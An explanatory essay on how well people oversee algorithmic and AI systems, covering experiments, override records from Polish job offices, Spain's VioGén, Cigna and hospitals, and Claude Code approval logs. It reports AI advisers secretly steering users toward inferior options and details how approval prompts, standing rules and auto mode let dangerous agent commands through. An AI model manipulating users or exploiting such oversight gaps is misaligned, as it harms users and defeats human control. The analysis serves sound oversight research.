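Both options in the farming trial were defensible, so the analysts who followed the agent made no mistake. But in September 2026 Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues published an experiment in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on whether people resist bad advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes how 233 people rated their options before and after consulting an AI adviser. They faced everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or responding to criticism at work, each with one best option and three inferior ones.

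Some of the advisers secretly aimed to promote an inferior option. They made the odds that a participant would prefer it about five to eight times as high, and shifted preferences by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called these advisers helpful. Participants gave ratings before they received any advice, so the experiment could detect people moving away from a view they had already expressed.

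In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some professionals had a system designed to be fair, and others had a generic one that discriminated. The researchers, who work mainly at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, followed the experiment with interviews and workshops.

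The European Commission reports that the professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which ran the study, adds that the fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions but didn't eliminate it.

This finding doesn't show that professionals obey machines, because people who followed both systems 80% of the time would produce the same result as people who followed both 20% of the time. The EU Policy Lab (2024) had earlier reported that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice". The two accounts differ greatly in emphasis but are compatible. If the fair system reduced gender bias, the advice must have had some influence.

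Human oversight is supposed to let good recommendations through and stop bad ones, but these professionals treated both alike. They may have protected some applicants by ignoring the discriminatory system, but other applicants presumably lost out when professionals ignored the fair one.

One likely reason is that a single case rarely reveals discrimination. A bank employee reviewing a recommendation to refuse a woman's loan can't tell from her file whether the system would have approved a man with the same income.

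### A dangerous command among routine ones

Outright errors should be easier to spot. An organisation can test whether reviewers catch them by placing a **seeded error**, an output it knows is wrong, among real outputs. The **catch rate** is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers stop.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of this kind. Claude Code can ask for permission before it runs a command, and each approval is a sign-off. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran in either case.

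Only 143 testers refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%, with a sampling margin of error of about two percentage points either way. It is a coincidence that the approval rate, 86%, matches the share of decisions in which the analysts followed their agent. Some testers may have clicked without reading, while others may have read carefully and still not recognised the danger. Failing to recognise the danger isn't deference, and the study could not distinguish the two groups.

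Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. A tester who refused one prompt in seven at random would have had about the same catch rate. In ordinary use people refuse only about 3% of these prompts, so the testers probably did better than random clicking, but the study doesn't show by how much.

Testers caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session, but about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. Habit is a plausible cause, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, the late group may have included more careless testers, because people who click quickly get through more prompts. Long sessions might also have involved harder tasks.

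To rule this out, the vendor could have randomly chosen the command's position before each session and made sure every tester reached it. Without this, the fall is good evidence that reviewers catch less late in a session, but weaker evidence that the earlier prompts caused it.

Even if the prompts caused the whole fall, they would explain only a small part of the failure. If every tester had done as well as those early in a session, about five in six would still have approved the dangerous command. Giving reviewers more breaks would therefore address only the smaller part of the problem.

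Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the figures when it announced that an automatic check, called auto mode, would replace permission prompts by default for many of its customers. Poor results from the testers strengthened the case for that change. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers stopped only six that it allowed.

There is no particular reason to doubt the count of 143, but the company chose the setting and the comparison. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command couldn't damage any project of their own. This may have made them less careful than they would be at work, although knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful.

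### Judging before seeing the output

According to KIberblick, Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for the user's view before giving their own. Green also considered this kind of measure promising. In a **blind first judgement** like this, the reviewer records a decision before seeing the machine's output. This is meant to get people to work through the evidence first and then use the output to check their answer, instead of starting from it.

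Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this on 48 people whom they describe as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from a system that the researchers described as 96% accurate. The researchers had edited the recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second block, 50% in the third and none in the last. In the last block they also paired each recording with a picture of a different heart sound, as another clue that something had gone wrong.

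Half the participants saw the recommendation before they listened. The other half first gave their own classification, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

As the recommendations got worse, participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Judging first did not help. In the last block, participants who judged first got 52% of their final answers right, against 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Since every recommendation in that block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, these figures are also the share of wrong recommendations that participants rejected.

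The physicians who judged first could still hear the difference. Their accuracy before they saw the recommendation did not change significantly across the four blocks, even when the pictures no longer matched the sounds. Suppose this unaided accuracy was 80%, and nobody who started with a wrong answer ended with a right one. Then for every 100 recordings in the last block, the physicians began with 80 right answers and kept 52. They gave up 28 of their 80 correct judgements, a deference rate of 35%.

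Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants questioned their own judgement more than they questioned the system. Their confidence in their first answers fell although those answers were as good as before, and it fell sooner than their trust in the system. This would also explain how judging first could backfire. Physicians who have just committed to an answer may take each contradiction from a supposedly excellent system as a sign of their own mistake. Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, rising to 18 when the researchers asked directly about changes.

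The results suggest that a blind first judgement did not bring the benefit the researchers had predicted, but they don't establish that judging first makes oversight worse. Each group had only 24 people, and the 12.5-point gap in the last block has a standard error of about 7 points, so that gap alone could well be due to chance. The difference in how the groups' results changed across the blocks was statistically significant (p = 0.037), but the groups barely differed when averaged over all the blocks.

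The blocks also came in the same order for everyone, so the trial can't fully separate the effect of bad recommendations from the effect of time. Unaided accuracy stayed stable, so tiredness probably doesn't explain the whole decline. But a real system would rarely go from 90% right to always wrong within 40 cases, and a physician in a clinic would know much more about the patient.

Participants in this trial also rejected good advice. In the first block, they scored 81% with a system that was right 90% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all of its advice.

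*A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* shows the same problem more clearly. Five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasound scans, half of which showed severe narrowing of the aortic valve, first without AI and then with it. Their misdiagnosis rate for severe disease was 20.6% without AI and improved only slightly with it, although the system had correctly given every severe case a high probability. Most of their mistakes involved a form of the disease that is harder to recognise, and these mistakes persisted even when the system pointed to the right diagnosis.

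Five cardiologists are too few to settle much, but they were doing routine work in their own specialty. They kept wrong answers, while the heart-sound participants gave up right ones. Asking people to judge first therefore makes their deference measurable, but doesn't reliably make them defer by the right amount.

### Differences between tasks, and change over months

The heart-sound participants who saw the recommendation first followed about a third of the wrong recommendations in the last block, and the testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands. The analysts were in between, at roughly 72%. These rates measure different things, but the circumstances also differed in ways that probably matter. The physicians only had to judge each recording. The dangerous command interrupted the testers while they were doing other work, and the analysts faced choices where following the machine did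 not make them less accurate. By the earlier account, the bank and personnel staff ignored most of the advice.

A benefits office therefore can't assume that its officers defer at the rate found in any of these experiments. Its officers judge claims as their main job, like the physicians, but they do it under pressure to clear the next file. The office can still learn from the experiments that a right to refuse and a professional background are not enough to make people use that right well. The analysts and physicians had both, and still often accepted outputs they would have rejected when working alone.

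The evidence on drift is much weaker. None of the four main experiments measured the same people's deference again weeks or months later. The analysts worked for about an hour, and the physicians classified 40 recordings. The heart-sound trial also couldn't test how people respond to a long record of good performance, because its system quickly got worse. Trust in the system fell slightly, from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale.

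Of these experiments, the one that recorded the testers' falling catch rate comes closest to showing drift, but it covers a single session. If a night's rest brought the testers back to 17% every morning, the fall would repeat each day without getting worse from month to month. If they instead started each day slightly lower than the day before, the office would have the slow decline that its comparisons with last year don't reveal. The study tested each person only once, so it can't show which of these would happen.

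## Override records from courts, public agencies, insurers and hospitals

Records from systems in daily use cover months or years, so they might show the drift that a one-hour experiment can't. But they usually don't include the decision that staff would have made without the machine. Many also give only one override rate for a single period, which can't show a trend, and an override rate doesn't show whether the overrides were right.

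### Poland's profiles of unemployed people

In May 2014 Polish job offices began sorting every unemployed person into one of three "profiles of assistance". A counsellor interviewed the person and answered 16 of the 24 questions on a form, and the software filled in the other eight from data it already held. The software then scored the answers and proposed a profile. About a third of people were put in the third profile, for those furthest from the labour market. This profile shut them out of most training and job schemes, and they had no right of appeal, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

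Counsellors could change the proposed profile, but they did so in only 0.58% of cases, or about one in 170. They knew about the option, since 49.3% of them had used it at least once, but the software discouraged its use. Accepting a profile required no explanation, while a counsellor who changed one had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect, and a message in green reminded her that the system registered every change.

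Counsellors were also short of time. In 2014 each was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people. One office put 60 to 70 people a day through interviews of about seven minutes, which is seven to eight hours of interviewing without a break. Across the country, the average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to fill in. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska infer that counsellors didn't actually ask some of the questions. Counsellors had to do any reconsidering of the software's proposal in those same few minutes.

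The 0.58% figure comes from a ministry report published in 2015, when the system was about a year old, so it gives the correction rate at one early point and not a trend. Later work by the same researchers puts the rate below 4%. Since the rate could have stayed the same or risen several times over, the published figures don't show whether counsellors deferred more as they got used to the software.

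Nobody recorded which profile the counsellors would have chosen alone, but they often seem to have had doubts. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that staff were reluctant to override the algorithm even though they were critical of it. In spring 2016 the ministry surveyed the job offices, and 327 replied. Flaszyńska (2020), in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*, reports that 44.6% said profiling did not help them direct support better, and 87.8% said the law attached the wrong kinds of help to the profiles. The survey shows widespread disagreement with the system's rules, but not how often counsellors disagreed with its individual proposals, because an office could object to what the third profile offered and still agree that a particular person belonged in it.

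There is also little evidence on whether counsellors changed the right profiles. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that in most job offices it inspected, unemployed people had trouble understanding some of the questions, and the suggested answers were open to interpretation. It concluded that this could put people in the wrong profile. If it did, counsellors who accepted nearly every proposal must have accepted some wrong ones, but the audit doesn't include a count.

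The override rate also misses some of the influence that counsellors did have. The questionnaire listed 22 reasons why someone might struggle to take up work, and homelessness wasn't among them. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" if she thought the only problem was the lack of an address. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the automatic score. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an essay published by the German internet research institute HIIG, describes similar variety. Many clerks let the computer decide, while others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment or fitted it to what the unemployed person wanted.

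A counsellor who picks answers so that the software proposes the profile she has in mind has decided the case herself, but the log contains an ordinary acceptance. The formula relating override rates to deference doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that a reviewer who disagrees either overrides or gives in. Poland's 0.58% override rate therefore understates how much counsellors decided. That is little comfort, because nobody outside the office could check their influence. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the list of answers from the people they interviewed, who couldn't see or correct what the counsellor had ticked.

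*How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, argues that research on oversight has concentrated on the limits of human attention and neglected the setting. It finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology shaped how Polish staff supervised the algorithm. That fits the details above, so the Polish rate depends as much on the green warning and the caseload as on the counsellors. Another country could install the same software without the warning and get a different rate.

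Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in June 2018 that some of the profiling provisions were unconstitutional. It also criticised the lack of a legal framework for people who wanted a different profile. Parliament abolished profiling with effect from June 2019, but the ministry kept the questionnaire as an optional aid and, as Flaszyńska explains, did not change how its two underlying scales are calculated. Offices no longer have to produce a score. A counsellor can still consult the scales and be swayed by them, but there is no longer a proposed profile for her to change, so there is no override rate.

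### Spain's VioGén risk scores

Spain launched VioGén in 2007 to bring together the public bodies that protect women from violent partners, and to predict which women face further attacks. A police officer asks a woman questions and enters her answers, and the software produces a risk score that determines her protection. At the lowest levels, officers discreetly check on her from time to time, and at the highest she gets an alarm button, among other measures.

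Officers can raise the score by hand if they think the danger is greater. A 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. The same 95% appears in Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGen System*, from an audit that began in 2021. If Eticas took its figure from the earlier study, a single measurement has been used to represent more than a decade of police work. Even if Eticas measured the rate again, two matching figures several years apart would show only that the override rate was stable, which doesn't rule out that officers were deferring to the system more.

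Spanish officers changed nearly nine times as large a share of outputs as Polish counsellors did, but they did not necessarily defer less. The table shows the deference rate implied by each record under different guesses about how often staff working alone would have departed from the software. For Spain, departing means giving a higher score than the software did.

| Share of outputs that staff alone would have changed | Deference rate in Poland (0.58% changed) | Deference rate in Spain (5% changed) |
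|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88% | 0% |
| 10% | 94% | 50% |
| 20% | 97% | 75% |

If Polish counsellors would have changed 1% of profiles and Spanish officers 20% of scores, the deference rate would be 42% in Poland and 75% in Spain. The ranking depends on these assumed percentages, because neither country measured the actual ones.

All the manual changes described in these accounts raise the risk score. An officer who thinks the software has overstated the danger leaves no record of that opinion, so the 5% includes only cases where officers raised the score. There is a good reason for this design, because a score that is too low can lead to a woman's death. But the override rate could fall simply because a revised formula gave higher scores and officers had less reason to raise them.

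The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) recounts the case of Lobna Hemid in Madrid in 2022, which shows how heavily officers can rely on a score. The VioGén software rated her as low risk, the police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. A single case can't show how often officers accept a score that they ought to raise, because some women with low scores will be attacked even if the scores are as accurate as possible. The article also reports that VioGén has reduced repeat attacks overall.

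Officers' overrides are hard to check against later events. If an officer raises a score, the woman gets more protection, and no attack follows, the extra protection may have prevented an attack, or there may have been no attack to prevent. The file would look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would need to compare similar women whose scores officers did and didn't raise. That is difficult because officers presumably raised scores for reasons the questionnaire didn't capture.

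Officers also don't know how the software weighs the answers. The psychologist Juan José López Ossorio, who has run VioGén almost since it began, told AlgorithmWatch that the software gives more weight to items that research has linked to reoffending, but he declined to disclose the formula. An officer who is worried by a husband's threats can't tell whether the score already fully reflects them. Raising the score might correct an omission or count the same threats twice.

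An AI Incident Database account of Eticas's audit describes human oversight of VioGén as minimal and inconsistent, and adds that officers raise the score less often when they feel overworked. That would be expected if an override takes effort, although the audit's sample was not representative of victims or lawyers in general. According to the same account, women may get different scores depending on who takes their case if there are no clear instructions on when to intervene. The account recommends that every audit assess human oversight over time. Eticas, which audits algorithms, could not easily do that itself because it had to reverse-engineer the system from outside, after offering the Spanish ministry a free internal audit several times since 2018 without success.

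*Spain overhauls ‘VioGén’ programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (Spain in English, 2025) reports that the government has since overhauled the programme following scrutiny of its effectiveness. The new version, VioGén 2, dropped the lowest rating, which had classed some women as facing no appreciable risk. This raised the minimum level of protection without any officer having to override a score. It also means that override rates from before and after the change are not comparable. Officers no longer need to raise scores from the lowest rating to the next, so their override rate could fall even if they are just as vigilant as before.

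### Cigna's claim reviews and the time spent on each

Time per case can reveal things that an override rate can't. The American health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to flag claims for tests and procedures that the company didn't accept for the diagnosis given. A company doctor then signed off the denials. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

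At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Spending two minutes on each claim would have taken 10,000 hours, or roughly 30 doctors working full time for the two months. Some claims may have received longer reviews than the average, but at most 1% can have received two minutes each, because those reviews alone would have used up all the recorded time.

The time Cigna's doctors spent on denials is much firmer evidence than the Polish or Spanish override rates. It doesn't depend on knowing what the doctors would have decided alone, because a doctor who hasn't opened the file has no independent view of the case. Whether their override rate was 1% or 10%, they spent too little time to have individually reviewed more than a small fraction of the denials.

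A very short time on a case rules out careful review, but a long time doesn't prove it, because a file can stay open while the reviewer answers the telephone. Once an organisation starts to judge reviewers by time per case, they can also leave files open on purpose, which is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. The Polish interviews are an intermediate case, since five minutes is enough to notice that a proposed profile is absurd, but probably not to find out why someone has turned down three jobs.

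The speed also does not show that the denials were wrong. Cigna defended the process as a way to handle claims for routine, low-cost procedures, and pointed out that the review took place after patients had been treated. A simple rule may well be right about most mismatches between a diagnosis and a test. But in that case the rule was making the decisions, and the doctor's signature only made them look like medical judgements. The record covers two months, so it too shows the level of human involvement in one period, not whether that level was falling. Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of their case to go ahead.

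The often-cited claim that 90% of insurers' algorithmic denials are wrong comes from a 2023 lawsuit against a different insurer, UnitedHealth, and is unrelated to PxDx. The suit concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs alleged that more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

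Together, those two allegations would mean that out of 10,000 denials, patients appealed about 20 and won about 18 of those appeals. We can infer very little from them about the other 9,980. Patients with a strong case and a relative to help with the paperwork are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the rest could be far lower than 90%, but it could still be high because some people give up on good claims. An insurer could estimate it by having independent doctors review a random sample of the unappealed denials.

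### Kentucky judges who went back to old habits

A 2011 Kentucky law made a risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision, in which a judge sets the conditions for releasing a defendant before trial. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, examined the law's effects in more than a million criminal cases. Judges significantly changed how they set bail after the law took effect, but gradually returned to their previous habits over the following years.

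This trend over several years runs against the expectation that deference rises with familiarity. Stevenson could see how Kentucky's judges set bail before the law, which gave her a fixed baseline for measuring both the initial shift and the drift back. That baseline is only a rough substitute for independent judgement, because it shows what judges did as a group with earlier defendants, not what each judge would have done with the case in front of her. Poland could have made a similar comparison if its offices had kept detailed records of whom they helped before 2014.

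Fear of blame may explain why judges drift away from the machine's recommendations when officials elsewhere seem to drift towards them. If a judge follows a recommendation to release someone who then commits a serious crime, her name is in the newspaper, but if she detains someone who would have come back to court without incident, nobody finds out. In the model of an officer's incentives, that makes a wrong acceptance much worse for her than a wrong override, which lowers the threshold for overriding. Judges also have professional standing and independence that a job-centre counsellor lacks. The direction of their overrides fits the blame explanation. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants in order to detain them, which raised detention rates.

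So deference to algorithmic advice can fall, though it is doubtful that the fall was good for anyone. Green concludes that American judges typically depart from the advice in harmful ways, and he cites studies in which they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. When judges in those courts went back to their old habits, they also brought back old biases.

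The judgement that the overrides were mostly bad is open to some dispute. Once a judge detains a defendant, the defendant can't miss a court date or commit a new offence outside jail, so the record never shows whether the defendant would have done either if released. Green himself notes that pretrial risk tools leave out some of the factors judges have to balance, and an override may reflect one of those factors. The racial disparities are harder to justify this way, because a legitimate omitted factor would have to be more common among Black defendants than among other defendants with the same score.

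Kentucky's experience does not support counting sign-offs, however. Judges were responsible for bail decisions before the law, just after it and several years later, so a count of decisions signed by judges would have stayed level while the tool's influence rose and then fell.

Legal independence doesn't protect every official in the justice system from over-trusting a machine. Green also cites a study of live facial recognition in London, where police officers judged the computer's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate, though they had no obligation to follow the system. This figure is direct evidence that the officers trusted the system too much because, unlike the Polish and Spanish figures, it compares their judgments with how often the matches were right.

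### Medication alerts that hospital staff dismiss

Hospital prescribing software warns a doctor when an order might be dangerous, for instance because the patient is allergic to the drug or already takes something that interacts with it. In *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2018) studied allergy, drug-interaction and duplicate-drug alerts and found that staff overrode 73% of them. Some official guidance treats frequent disagreement as a sign of meaningful oversight, and these staff would rate very highly by that standard.

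The override rate is high partly because of how the software works. In a benefits office the officer reacts to the machine's output, whereas in a hospital the doctor enters her order before any alert appears. Her order is effectively a blind first judgement, and each alert marks a disagreement with it. Medication alert logs are therefore among the few ordinary logs that record independent disagreement. Among orders that trigger an alert, the deference rate is the share of alerts that doctors accept, about 27%.

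It also means that overriding is the easy option. The doctor has already decided what to prescribe, so dismissing the alert lets her carry on, while accepting it means choosing another drug or dose. Someone who sees dozens of alerts a day, most of them irrelevant, can learn to dismiss them without reading, just as a benefits officer can learn to approve without reading. Inattention can therefore produce a high override rate in a hospital and a low one in a benefits office.

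Nanji and colleagues also assessed whether the overrides were appropriate and found that about 60% were. At their rates, 1,000 alerts would lead to roughly 730 overrides, about 440 of them appropriate and 290 not. Nearly all overrides of duplicate-drug warnings were appropriate, but very few overrides of warnings about a patient's kidney function were. A hospital that looked only at the overall rate could not tell that its staff were handling one kind of warning well and another badly.

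The override rate also depends on which alerts the hospital shows. Suppose it switches off 300 of the 1,000 warnings because doctors always dismiss them, and are right to. Doctors would then override about 430 of the remaining 700, and the override rate would fall from 73% to 61%. They would seem to have become more deferential, even though they treated the remaining alerts exactly as before.

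## Approval logs from AI coding agents

AI coding agents can leave a much fuller record than a hospital's alert log, which has entries only where the software flagged an order. Many of these agents stop before each consequential step and wait for a person to allow it. The maker of Claude Code, one such agent, has also published approval figures from everyday use.

### What the agent asks and what the log keeps

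A coding agent takes an instruction in plain language, such as a request to fix a failing test, and carries it out in many small actions. It reads and edits files and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system that can do anything from listing a folder to deleting a database. In Manual mode, Claude Code pauses before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, though most commands that only read run without a prompt. When it pauses, the developer sees the command and a short description of it, as in the example of running a project's tests in Anthropic's guide to permissions. The developer can allow the command, allow it and not be asked again about commands of that kind, hand approval over to an automatic check, or refuse.

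*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) sorts safeguards into categories, and human approval is the only one that halts the agent until a person decides. Each approval therefore comes at a definite point between the agent's request and its action.

An organisation that turns on Claude Code's event logging gets an entry for every permission decision, with the tool, the time, the answer and a label for where the answer came from. Anthropic's guide to monitoring defines six labels. In ordinary interactive sessions they mean the following:

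| Label | What happened |
|---|---|
| user_temporary | The developer allowed the action once, or allowed file access for the rest of the session |
| user_permanent | The developer allowed it and asked not to see such requests again |
| user_reject | The developer refused |
| user_abort | The developer dismissed the prompt without answering |
| hook | A script that the organisation or developer had set up gave the answer |
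| config | Usually a saved rule, company policy, the session's mode or a built-in exemption settled it, with no prompt |

The benefits office's log has no equivalent of the last row, so nobody can tell from it which approvals a rule could have produced. Claude Code can also record how long it waited for each answer, so an auditor could run the kind of check that exposed Cigna's 1.2-second reviews.

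The log doesn't show what the developer would have done without the request, or whether she understood it. By default, it also omits the text of the command. Even the full text can be uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts show a command but not its effects, so a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever code the script contains.

Few developers seem to use these records. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who work with coding agents, and only 20% said they logged or audited what the agents did.

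### Whether approval rose from 93% to 97%

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of manual prompts. In August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. The two figures suggest that refusals more than halved in five months, from 7% to 3%. That would be the kind of drift the Polish and Spanish records couldn't show.

The figures are too vague to show that users' behaviour changed. Neither article gives the sample, the period or a definition of a prompt, and a small difference in counting could produce the whole gap between the March and August approval rates. For example, Claude Code can draw up a plan and ask the developer to approve it before it edits any code. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of single permission requests. If plans made up one in nine of the prompts in the March count, and the August count left them out, the approval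 rate would have risen from 93% to 97% without any change in users' behaviour.

Saved permissions could also distort the count. In an interactive session, a command that matches a saved permission gets the "config" label. In sessions that run through Anthropic's developer kit or without a person at the keyboard, every later match is labeled as the developer's own approval. A count that included those sessions would contain approvals that nobody gave at the time.

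Even if Anthropic counted the same way both times, it released new models between March and August, and a better agent makes fewer requests worth refusing. It is safe to conclude only that users allow well over nine in ten requests.

An approval rate that high can be consistent with careful review. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published both figures in articles promoting auto mode, its automatic check, but it also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Suppose one request in 1,000 would do real damage. A perfect reviewer would refuse only that one and approve 99.9%. Users who refuse 3% turn down 30 requests in every 1,000, and at most one of those could be the dangerous one.

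The other refusals must have different reasons, and the survey by Wu and colleagues suggests some. In that survey, 65% of developers said they intervene in an agent's work because it has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it has changed more than they requested. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A refusal rate therefore mostly reflects how well the agent follows instructions. Testing whether people notice danger requires planting a dangerous command, as the vendor did with the 1,053 testers.

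Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, and contrasts it with the 39% of plans they reject. People probably read plans more carefully, but a plan also covers a whole task, so there is more in it to disagree with. Rejecting a plan is also an ordinary step in drafting it, since the developer picks "No, keep planning" and types what to change, whereas refusing a command without a comment stops the agent's work.

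If developers do most of their thinking when reviewing the plan, one approval there can cover many decisions. According to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, the first option for approving a plan normally also switches the session to auto mode. The developer may then see few or no further prompts for that task, so the number of sign-offs would fall even if she had considered the plan carefully.

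Developers' own accounts are better evidence of reflexive approval than the 97%. In the survey, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were only slightly less likely to do this than the others (61% against 67%), a difference that chance could easily explain. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to do it than those who didn't (70% against 43%). This gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how long and how often people had used agents.

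These are self-reports from volunteers, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, bots and suspiciously fast answers. But the data don't come from a company with a product to sell. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and reached a similar view. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue.

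### Permission given in advance

A developer can avoid repeated approval prompts by writing a standing rule that allows a whole class of commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created such a rule for shell commands, and Anthropic says the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users have a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% have one allowing any command that starts with the name of a programming language, such as Python. A Python rule is almost as permissive, because Python will run any program the agent writes. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule let the agent run almost anything; in the second, about a quarter of all users did.

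A standing rule is a decision made in advance, and it can be a careful one. A developer who allows the agent to run her project's tests, and nothing else, has used her judgement once for hundreds of cases. But the rule changes what the approval figures mean. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 commands, and the developer is prompted for each one and refuses 30. She then saves a rule covering 600 of them, including 12 that she would have refused.

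| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Permission prompts | 1,000 | 400 |
| Commands she refuses | 30 | 18 |
| Refusals as a share of prompts | 3% | 4.5% |
| "Accept" entries in the log | 970 | 982 |

The developer now stops fewer commands, but her refusal rate has gone up, so she looks stricter. A manager who counted every "accept" entry as a human approval would wrongly conclude that human control had increased slightly. The labels prevent that mistake, since 600 of those entries would be labeled "config". They don't identify the cause, however, because commands allowed by the developer's rule, company policy or the session's mode all get the same label.

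*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared rules that people wrote themselves with approval of each action and with automatic review. Its 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, the written rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and a person had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when they came up. This can happen when people write a rule that refers doubtful cases back to them and then approve those cases.

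A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips nearly all approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that this kind of automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 of 290 reports, and that users accepted the risk because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. These sessions barely affect the 97% figure, which covers only requests that reached a person.

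The group that still answers prompts has since become smaller and less typical. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode in March as a trial for teams. It became the default for most individual and team plans in August. Recent versions start terminal sessions in auto mode by default on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that use Claude Code's settings for American health-privacy law. Developers who switch back to Manual mode are probably more cautious than average. Any new approval rate Anthropic publishes could therefore be well below 97% even if no individual developer has become more careful.

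### More automatic approval and more interruption

Skipped approval prompts are an incomplete measure of human oversight, because people can also stop an agent while it is working. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked both. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops) among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

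The two trends are compatible. A developer who answers every prompt can correct the agent by refusing a request, so she rarely needs to interrupt it. Once she turns the prompts off, interrupting becomes her main way to object. Anthropic interprets this as a change in strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

If that is right, the number of sign-offs can understate or overstate human oversight. A developer who watches the agent closely and stops it when it goes wrong might have no recorded approvals, while a colleague who clicks "yes" to everything has hundreds. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

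Anthropic's figures don't show that watching the agent makes up for the lost approvals, because some turns contain more actions than others. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each instruction led to about 5 actions when the user appeared to be a novice and about 12 when the user appeared to be an expert. Those ratings measure skill at the task, not time with the product. But if new and experienced users differed by the same amount, new users who interrupt 5% of turns would interrupt once per 100 actions, and experienced users who interrupt 9% would interrupt 0.75 times per 100 actions. The experienced users' rate would be nearly twice as high per turn but a quarter lower per action, and they would also have given up most of their chances to refuse an action.

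The Decoder, a technology news site, summarized the same study as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often, which is also fair because they leave about 91% of turns alone.

Many interruptions have little to do with control. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Interruptions also come after the agent has started. That is usually soon enough for a code edit, which a developer can undo, but too late if the agent has already deleted a database.

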